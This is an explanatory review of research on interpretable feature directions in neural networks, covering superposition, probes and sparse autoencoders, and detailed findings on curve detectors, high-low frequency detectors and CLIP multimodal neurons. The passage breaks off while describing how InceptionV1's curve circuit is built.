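# Interpretable feature directions in vision models and language models: what has been found and how reliable it is

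## What is a feature direction, and how can one be tested?

A feature direction is a weighted sum of the activations of units in one layer of a neural network that rises and falls with some property of the input that a person can name, such as a curve in an image or the sentiment of a sentence. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for such directions because training sets a network's millions or billions of numbers without labeling any of them. Developers design only the training process, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A direction with a reliable label would let researchers understand part of the network's computation and perhaps adjust it.

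The view that networks store features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that two new papers used the phrase in 2022 and 447 did in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it, which is one reason to be careful about what counts as evidence for a direction.

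### Activations, neurons and layers

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit of a layer is a neuron, and the number it outputs for a given input is its activation. If a layer of three neurons outputs 2, 1 and 0, its output is the point (2, 1, 0) in a space with three axes, one for each neuron. This is the layer's activation space, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of axes.

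An image classifier takes the red, green and blue values of every pixel and returns a probability for each of its class labels. Most of the early work on features examined convolutional classifiers, which run the same detectors at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) shows the activations of one layer as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, the third gives the detector, or channel, and each cell holds one activation. A channel that detects floppy ears produces a map of the image, with high values wherever a floppy ear appears. Researchers often treat the whole channel as one neuron, since its weights are the same at every position. A direction in the layer is then a mixture of channels.

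A transformer language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one running vector for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, while feed-forward layers, known as MLPs, work on each token separately. Both kinds of layer read from the stream and add their results back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. At the end, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

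The two main places to look for features in a language model are the hidden units inside the MLP layers (MLP neurons) and the residual stream. A typical MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. More importantly, the layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which sets the neurons apart from other directions in the layer. The stream has no such step, so if you rotated it and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. The stream's individual axes should therefore have no special meaning in theory, but in practice they stand out somewhat. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

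The choice of location affects results a good deal. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the parts of a model that make verbs agree with their subjects. They needed about a hundredth as many MLP neurons as coordinates of the vector that the MLP layer adds to the residual stream.

### Reading and changing a direction

A direction is a vector of length one in activation space, with one weight for each neuron. Reading an activation h along a direction v means taking their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The result is how far h extends along v.

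Suppose a layer's state is h = (2, 1, 0) and the feature direction is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The reading along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2.0. If v tracks positive sentiment, 2.0 is the amount of positive sentiment in the layer's state. Adding 3v, which is (1.8, 2.4, 0), changes the state to (3.8, 3.4, 0) and raises the reading to 5.0. A vector added in this way to change a model's output is called a steering vector. Subtracting 2v from h instead lowers the reading to zero, which is called ablating the direction. Neither change affects readings at right angles to v, so the reading along (0.8, −0.6, 0) stays at 1.0.

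A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on everything else. The direction v in the example combines two neurons, and the same arithmetic works for thousands. The best-known early case comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests a gender direction that need not line up with any single axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for layers such as MLPs and convolutional layers, where the architecture makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

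The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses it for directions inside the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. It is safer to distinguish a property of the input from the way a network stores it. For example, whether a sentence is a question is a fact about the sentence regardless of any network, and a particular network may represent that fact as a direction.

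### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Directions other than single neurons are useful because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle visual trait, they used feature visualisation, which means optimising an image until it activates the neuron strongly. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

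The same network shows how such neurons may arise. A neuron in one of its middle layers detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place and a later layer can still distinguish them. The term now covers the general proposal that networks "linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons", as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) puts it.

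The smallest interesting case puts three features into two neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives them the directions a = (1, 0), b = (−1/2, √3/2) and c = (−1/2, −√3/2), which point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −1/2. When each active feature has strength 1, the readings are as follows.

| Active features | State of the two neurons | Reading along a | Reading along b | Reading along c |
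|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only a is active, a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero and leaves the correct one. When a and b are both active, each halves the other's reading, an effect called interference. When all three are active, they cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity by letting the three directions stand for red, green and blue, so that a dark red and a medium salmon pink end up at the same point. If no more than two features are ever active, the point determines which they are and how strong, but recovering the strengths takes more than a dot product.

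So superposition helps only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training alone can produce superposition when features are sparse. They built small networks that compress a list x of artificial features into fewer dimensions and trained them to reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where each column of W is the direction for one feature and b is a learned offset. The training error weighted some features more heavily than others. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

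The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Storing an extra feature is useful, but in a linear network the interference from overlapping directions always outweighs the benefit. The ReLU changes this balance because, when only one feature is active, it sets negative interference to zero, and a slightly negative b removes small positive interference as well. These are tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Researchers still disagree about how much real networks rely on superposition.

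Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to read every feature by a dot product with only a small error. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as long as few are active at once. Non-linear methods of reading the features would need only about k log(m/k) neurons.

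Their analysis also distinguishes the direction that writes a feature into the layer from the direction that reads it out. The reading of feature i is a sum over every feature j present, where each term is j's strength times the dot product of i's reading vector with j's writing vector. Reading i without interference therefore requires a reading vector at right angles to the writing vectors of the other features. Suppose a layer writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). The weights (1, −0.75) then read "cat" with no interference from "happy", since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. But adding (1, −0.75) to the layer would lower "happy" as well as raise "cat", so a direction that is excellent for detecting a property can be a poor one for changing it.

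Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, as the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If a two-neuron layer stores one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features because neither direction lines up with a single neuron. But the layer stores only two features, and they do not interfere because their directions are at right angles.

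### How researchers find directions

Researchers have found most of the directions in the literature with four methods. The oldest is to inspect individual neurons by looking at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and naming what those inputs have in common. Another is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a chosen property from activations, and use its weights as the direction. A third, the difference-of-means method, subtracts the average activation over inputs without the property from the average over inputs with it. The fourth is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has its own direction, which someone must then label.

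Researchers who use probes or differences of means start with a concept and look for where the network represents it, while those who inspect neurons or use sparse autoencoders start with part of the network and look for a concept that fits. A probe may detect something that merely correlates with the concept and that the network never uses. Labels based on the examples that activate a direction most strongly can mislead because people find patterns too easily. Sharkey and colleagues note that this labeling method often produces plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. They conclude that a label is a hypothesis until someone tests it, and that researchers have too often skipped this testing.

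### Four tests

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only for a particular model, location in that model, dataset and definition of the feature. Most tests of a direction change one part of the original set-up and check whether the claim still holds.

One way to test a feature direction is to change the inputs. A label based on one set of examples should predict the readings on another. Results from one set may not hold on a broader one. Using word-vector arithmetic, GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger test with a wider range of relations.

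One can test a direction by adding it to the network's activations or ablating it, then checking whether the output changes as expected from the label. Without this intervention, measuring activity along the direction shows only that it correlates with the property, which could also be true of a signal that the rest of the network doesn't use.

One test is to run the method again with a different random seed or data sample and check whether it finds the same direction. If it does not, the direction depends on the procedure as well as the network. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had one.

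Another test is to look for the same feature in other networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers of different designs, AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, though they called their evidence anecdotal. A direction found in only one network may still describe that network correctly, but it cannot serve as a guide to others.

A direction can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two dictionary entries in a language model, found with a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Both were active on the word "green" and in green-related contexts, and both directly favoured "green" words in the output. On that evidence, they would usually get the same label. The researchers then asked the model for the colour of grass and suppressed each entry in turn. Suppressing one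 changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

The inert entry turned out to feed into later parts of the model that handle hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that entry changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. The label "green" had predicted only when the entry would be active, while "green, as a hex code" also predicted its effect. Anthropic describes the work as preliminary, but a small follow-up suggests that such cases are hard to spot from labels alone. The team assembled ten groups of similar-looking entries, with only one entry in each group affecting a given prompt, and asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only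 the inputs that activated each entry most strongly. Information about which later entries each one fed into improved the score to 0.381.

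## Which basic features have been found in image classifiers?

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published an inventory of the first five layers of InceptionV1, which hold 1,056 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons. The network was trained on ImageNet, 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The researchers sorted the neurons into families, such as line detectors and fur detectors, whose members respond to variations of one pattern. The patterns range from edges in the first layer to crude animal heads in the fifth. To decide what a neuron detects, they looked at the photographs that activated it most strongly, feature visualisations, its weights from the previous layer and how the next layer uses it.

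### Edges, lines and textures

InceptionV1's first layer, conv2d0, consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors. A Gabor filter is a small pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, and a neuron with such weights responds to an edge at a particular angle and position. Colour-contrast detectors respond where a colour meets its near opposite, such as blue next to yellow. The OpenAI researchers found both types in the first layer of every vision model they examined, though InceptionV1's are unusually messy. They suspect this is because the training signal barely reached the early layers, as the network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

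Gabor filters almost always come in pairs in which one filter's weights are the negative of the other's. Suppose one filter gives 1 for an edge with the light side on the left. If the light side is on the right, it gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. After the ReLU, the other filter gives 0 for the first edge and 1 for the second. A neuron in the next layer that adds the two outputs therefore receives 1 whichever side is light.

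The second layer, conv2d1, contains many neurons known as complex Gabor detectors. They respond to an edge at a given angle regardless of which side is light, and they tolerate small shifts in its position. Each neuron in conv2d1 takes input from only one position in the layer below, so this tolerance comes from adding up several Gabor filters with similar angles. Neuroscientists have long known of cells in the visual system that behave similarly, called complex cells.

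Neurons in the third layer, conv2d2, take input from a three-by-three block of positions, so they can join edges together. About a quarter of them are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one long line than to the stripes of a Gabor filter. Others respond to corners, tiny curves or lines that spread apart, and one responds to a very small circle. A tiny curve detector combines short edge segments whose angles change from one position to the next. An incomplete version of a shape still moderately activates these early shape detectors. The layer also has detectors for hatching, for fine and coarse textures, and for a patch of one colour surrounded by another.

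### Curves, fur and boundaries

The fourth layer, mixed3a, is much more varied. Its black-and-white detectors respond to the absence of colour. Almost all of their large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour switches them off. Small circle detectors combine the early curves and circles of conv2d2. Triangle detectors, named for the shape that activates them, combine lines at different angles, but later layers mostly seem to use them as general detectors of several edges, or together with other neurons to find convex boundaries.

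Curve detectors appear in earlier forms before reaching their full form in the fifth layer, mixed3b. Olah and colleagues found that the full detectors respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron prefers one orientation, and together the neurons cover all orientations. The weights connecting an early curve detector to a full one with the same orientation themselves form a curve. When the early detector detects a short piece of curve at any point along it, the full detector's activation increases. Early detectors with the opposite orientation reduce its activation.

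Other neurons in mixed3b combine curves into circles, spirals, S-shapes and bumps. Others detect eyes, very small heads, and fur that parts like hair on a person's head. The fur detectors combine simpler neurons from mixed3a, each of which responds to fur running in a particular direction, so that the directions converge. These detectors may exist because ImageNet has so many pictures of dogs.

The boundary detectors in mixed3b, which at first look like ordinary edge or curve detectors, combine several signs that one object has ended and another has begun, such as a change of colour, an edge, or a line that stops. Most of them respond regardless of the direction of the change. Perhaps their most important input comes from a family of neurons in mixed3a that the team had not expected to find.

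### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons of this type in mixed3a, a layer of InceptionV1. Each responds when one side of its part of the image has fine detail that alternates quickly between light and dark (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency). Neuroscientists had found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals long before anyone found them in InceptionV1, but no similar finding had suggested high-low frequency detectors.

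The photographs that activate these neurons most strongly often show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the metal mesh of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neurons also respond to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. They therefore detect a change in texture whether or not it marks the edge of an object. Feature visualisation supports this reading. When researchers optimised a batch of images both to activate the neuron and to differ from one another, every image still contrasted fine texture with coarse texture.

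The researchers then tested the neurons on artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images, varied the ratio between the two patterns' frequencies and recorded each neuron's activation for every combination. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360 degrees.

The weights suggest that mixed3a builds high-low frequency detectors by placing fine and coarse texture detectors from the previous layer, conv2d2, side by side. These inputs respond to texture regardless of its angle. The strongest inputs to every high-low frequency detector fall into the same two clusters of conv2d2 neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse. Conv2d2 could instead have detected contrasts in texture at particular angles, leaving mixed3a to refine them.

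To check whether the clusters were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights as the sum of a few simpler patterns. Each pattern pairs a non-negative mixture of neurons from the earlier layer with a map of where that mixture raises or lowers the detector's activation. The method recovered one mixture for high frequencies and one for low, each of which is a direction in the earlier layer. When the researchers showed the network artificial images with a single texture, activations along these directions depended on the texture's frequency and hardly at all on its angle.

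The maps are close to mirror images: wherever fine texture raises the activation, coarse texture lowers it. A simplified detector for "fine on the left, coarse on the right" would compute

(fine on left − fine on right) + (coarse on right − coarse on left).

An image that fits the description gives (1 − 0) + (1 − 0) = 2, and its mirror image gives −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Fine texture on both sides gives (1 − 1) + (0 − 0) = 0.

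One input, a neuron in conv2d2, fits this scheme less neatly because it already detects contrasts in texture and so could have passed on an oriented signal. Its weights suggest that it mostly serves as another fine-texture detector. InceptionV1 has a narrow bottleneck between the two layers, which may make the two mixtures unusually clean, although the researchers found similar mixtures in networks without it.

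To see how the network uses these detectors, the researchers ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall strength of their weights from the high-low frequency detectors. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. One of them detects vertical boundaries and has strong positive weights from detectors facing either way, so it responds whichever side is blurred. A negative weight can mean that a neuron detects an object that should continue unbroken in some direction, so a sudden change of texture there is evidence against the object. The researchers inferred these uses from the weights and did not test them by removing the detectors.

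### Labeling neurons by hand and automatically

The OpenAI researchers wrote whole articles about a few families of neurons, including high-low frequency detectors, but spent only a few minutes on many other neurons. They suspect that some families reflect real groupings, while others are categories of convenience or ones they have little confidence in. They leave open whether there is a better way to sort the neurons. Many neurons in layer mixed3b fit no family well because they are too complex to describe as simple shapes and not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be a step toward detecting an animal's body part but still respond to many other things.

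An automatic method would at least treat every neuron alike. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared neurons with Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked the pixels that belong to more than a thousand concepts. These include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, the method finds the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions and marks the regions above that level. It then calculates how well those regions overlap with each concept:

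overlap = pixels in both the region and the concept ÷ pixels in either.

The neuron counts as a detector if its highest overlap with any concept exceeds 0.04, and it is named after that concept. This threshold is low. If a neuron's regions and a concept each cover 100 pixels, eight shared pixels are enough, because together they cover 192 pixels and 8 ÷ 192 is about 0.042.

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels on an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They used only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a label written by a person. Raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and judged whether the automatic label described most of them. The raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first convolutional layer and 71% in the fifth. A second group of raters accepted 82% and 91% of the labels written by people for the same layers. Bau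 and colleagues attribute the low first-layer figure for automatic labels to Broden, whose colours and textures cover only a minority of what the neurons there detect.

The OpenAI researchers noticed the same problem in InceptionV1. Network Dissection found only weak matches for many mixed3b neurons that looked to them like detectors of curves, eyes or boundaries, and the match was often an object that such an early layer is unlikely to recognise. For instance, it matched neuron 372 with cats, understandably, since cats and whiskers appear together, but the neuron seems to respond to whiskers that point left. Broden has no label for left-pointing whiskers because it merges concepts that differ only in position, such as left and right.

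### Dog heads

About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, and many of the later neurons in InceptionV1 respond to dogs. One responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Its feature visualisation shows an anatomically impossible head, but the photographs that activate it most strongly do show dog heads.

Olah and colleagues found that, over three layers, InceptionV1 has one set of neurons for dog heads facing left and a mirrored set for dog heads facing right. Each set inhibits the other, which sharpens the difference between them. Neurons in the following layer take positive input from both sets and respond to heads facing either way. This is more orderly than detecting eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, which could also let a network recognise a dog's head from any angle.

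The arrangement also covers position, so neurons that detect a head together with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. Where the left-facing and right-facing sets join, the weights spread out from the centre in a different direction for each, which lets the snouts meet at the same point. This is only part of the mechanism, because eyes and fur also influence the final neurons through more direct routes. Olah and colleagues inferred the mechanism from the weights and had not yet tested it by editing them.

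The dog head neuron responds to quite different images, but they all show dog heads. It is therefore not polysemantic, unlike a neuron in the same network that responds to both cats and cars.

### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

InceptionV1 learned only from category labels, while CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from images and their captions on the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained together to give similar outputs for an image and its caption. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the image network in four versions of CLIP. Many neurons in that layer respond to a subject in whatever form it appears.

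One neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them or to text. A 2005 study of the human brain inspired the comparison. It found a neuron that responded to photographs and sketches of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

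Other neurons in CLIP respond to regions of the world, emotions, religions, art styles, holidays, brands or seasons. One neuron responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports a check of 50 neurons from the layer to estimate how common such neurons are. The researchers judged 76% of them interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but partly understandable, and 6% remained unexplained.

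The researchers studied a neuron for Donald Trump in more depth by sorting about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. At lower levels, it also responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognise, and instead represents them with combinations of related neurons. The name of a person neuron therefore describes only its strongest activations, and its weaker ones can help represent other people.

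Because CLIP links images with words, text added to a picture can mislead it. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, an article released alongside the research, a neuron for finance responds both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$", and adding those characters to a picture of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The article also reports that CLIP can often recognize San Francisco in a photograph, but the researchers found no neuron for the city and no simple combination of neurons such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along some other direction or in a more complicated structure.

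A later paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, labels neurons by their effect on the model's output through subsequent attention layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, but its effect often corresponded to several unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. This may be consistent with the earlier count of interpretable neurons, because the method was different and the model was a transformer rather than a convolutional network. In a convolutional CLIP, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) separated each neuron's effect into the routes it takes through different parts of the final attention layer. Some routes corresponded to a narrower concept than the whole neuron did.

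### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and gives each patch its own running vector, just as a language model does for each token of text. Recent studies of these models mostly use sparse autoencoders to look for features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three models: a standard image classifier, the image side of CLIP, and DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images. The researchers then labeled about 6,600 latents by hand. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts rated latents as easier to interpret than individual neurons.

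Much as in InceptionV1, early layers represent colours and lines, while later ones represent parts of objects and whole objects. The classifier's second layer contains curve detectors that each prefer one angle and together cover all angles. The classifier divides the image into patches, which affects some of its latents. One latent in the earliest layer responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner fits inside a single patch. Other latents respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the image shows.

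*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and looked at which ones matter most for different tasks. The 50 latents that matter most for outlining objects all respond along contours. Those that matter for estimating depth include one group that responds to converging lines of perspective, one to shadows and one to abrupt changes in fine detail. This last group responds to much the same pattern as the high-low frequency detectors.

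Classification relies partly on a kind of latent that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere". For images of a rabbit, one such latent is active across the background but not on the rabbit. This activity disappeared when the researchers masked the rabbit, so the latent doesn't just detect background. A map of where a latent is active can therefore be misleading about what it depends on. DINOv2 also has four extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch. Hundreds of latents are active only on the registers and respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

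Some latents match broad categories. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in DINOv2 that respond to nearly all the ImageNet classes under a heading in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. They found latents for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Of the 491,520 latents across all layers, only 479, fewer than one in a thousand, covered more than 99% of the classes under their heading. Six of the same number of random directions did so, and none of the model's own units did.

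It is less clear how well the typical latent matches a label. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 sparse autoencoders on patches from three vision models. A language model labeled latents from written descriptions of the patches, then used each label to predict the latent's activations on other images. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder. The descriptions lose visual detail, which may have lowered the correlations. A separate measure of interpretability, based on how similar the images that activate a latent are, ranked the autoencoders differently.

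It is hard to identify what a latent tracks, partly because several properties can share the same patch of an image. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show two latents with nearly identical top images, where one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. The researchers distinguished the two by raising and lowering each latent's activation and using a decoder to turn the altered vectors back into images. To test whether such images help in general, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of evidence about a latent and asked which of two similar photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for latents from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

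| Evidence about the latent | Correct on bird photographs (NABirds) | Correct on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Strongly activating and altered images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The altered images raised accuracy on the bird photographs, where the differences between species are subtle, but lowered it on ImageNet. Weakly activating images raised accuracy on both datasets, and by more than the altered images did on birds. Written descriptions, which researchers usually use to report what a latent detects, gave the lowest accuracy on the bird photographs.

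## Do curve detectors really detect curves?

Researchers have studied ten curve detectors in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1, perhaps more closely than any other neurons in an image classifier. A team at OpenAI expected to understand them in a week but spent months. Most specialists accept that networks learn to detect edges, but many doubted that they learn to detect things like ears or faces. Curves are a useful test case because they lie between the two. They are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is early enough in the network that a person can trace its connections back to the input.

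The researchers separated four claims that calling a neuron a curve detector can involve. Causality means that the curve itself, rather than something that often appears with curves, activates the neuron. Generality means that the neuron responds to curves with a wide range of radii, regardless of colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the neuron has no second, unrelated use. Family means that the ten neurons detect the same shape at different angles and together cover all angles.

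Olah and colleagues summarised the evidence in seven arguments, based on feature visualisation, photographs, drawn images, rotated photographs, the weights that build the neurons, the later neurons that use them, and a hand-written copy of the circuit.

### Visualisations and photographs

When the researchers optimised images to activate a curve detector strongly, they always got curves, even when they also rewarded variety among the images. Olah and colleagues take this as evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire, since the optimisation added everything in the image to raise the activation. The result also makes it unlikely that the neuron responds about equally to two unrelated things, as the neuron for cats and cars does. But the method shows only what produces extreme activations, and a neuron could behave differently at ordinary ones.

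The ImageNet photographs that activate a curve detector most strongly contain curves at the expected angle, while those that activate it moderately contain flatter or tilted curves. This rules out the possibility that the neuron responds to curves only in artificial images, but it can't establish that the curves cause the activation. For example, many of the top photographs for neuron 379 of mixed3b (3b:379) show clocks, so it could be a clock detector.

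To find out what activated 3b:379, the researchers calculated the contribution of each neuron in the previous layer by multiplying its activation by its weight. They then used feature visualisation to turn these contributions into an image, which showed that the curves in the photographs, such as the rims of the clocks, activated the neuron.

### One neuron at every level of activation

Purity is harder to establish, because a second use might appear only at weak activations. The researchers examined 3b:379 in the most detail. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, so it is usually far from active. It fires (has an activation above zero) in about 11% of cases, and activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger.

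One of the researchers labeled over 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The four labels were curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred angle, and images with no curve. The sample had a fixed number of images from each activation range, so that rare, strong activations were well represented. The labels matched the activations closely. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and the most negative came from curves at the wrong angle.

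The evidence looks weaker when one counts how often the neuron fires. Most firings are weak, and many of the images behind them have no obvious curve. Clear curves are so rare in photographs that the strong firings are invisible on a plot of how often each activation occurs. The researchers therefore also calculated how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's expected value, which is its average output:

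contribution = probability of the activation × size of the activation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 image patches with no visible curve, and an activation of 300 on 10 patches with a clear one. Curves then account for only 9% of the firings but 75% of the total activation (3,000 of 4,000). The second figure is a better guide to the neuron's influence on the next layer, which receives the activation multiplied by a weight. For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the contribution to expected value.

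That leaves 45% for images the labeler put in the other two groups. The researchers attribute this to labeling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activate the neuron. The labeler found subtle curves hard to judge, partly because looking at hundreds of curves produced after-images. When the team visualised what had activated the neuron, many of the supposedly curveless images turned out to contain faint curves. This explanation is plausible, but the team that had proposed the neuron's label was using feature visualisation to correct a person's judgement. With only one labeler, the study also couldn't measure how often two people would agree.

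### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

To exclude the clocks and other things that accompany curves in photographs, the researchers drew curves with different angles and radii on plain backgrounds and recorded the neurons' activations. Some drawings activated the neurons very strongly, up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and filling or colouring the shapes made little difference. This rules out explanations based on a particular object, texture or colour.

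A detector for short edges at the right orientation might also respond to such drawings. The researchers tested this with two straight lines that meet at a corner. A curve detector responded weakly when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and more strongly when both did. The response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into a smooth arc. So the neurons respond to edges and angles, but they respond more strongly to curves.

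The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could change a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The researchers varied only these two properties, and they suspect that changing individual pixels could disrupt the neurons even more. They found the same fragility in other neuron families, as early as the second layer. Curve detectors therefore respond to many types of curve, but they don't always respond similarly to two nearly identical images.

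To test whether the detectors form a family, the researchers took photographs that activated one detector and rotated them. As that detector's activation fell, the activation of the detector for the next angle rose. This rules out the possibility that the detectors are unrelated neurons that each happen to respond to some curved object. However, the ten neurons' responses leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of angles. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill these gaps, and Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors that fill gaps.

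Curve detectors also respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, an effect the researchers call combing. The effect occurs in line detectors too, and in networks trained on photographs of places. It may be useful because wheels and clocks have such lines. It may also help with detecting fur, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to build the detector from earlier neurons. The researchers did not favour any of these explanations.

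### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

The last three arguments concern the circuit, meaning the neurons involved and the weights that connect them. As *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) summarises it, Gabor filters feed into rough line detectors. These feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed into the full curve detectors.

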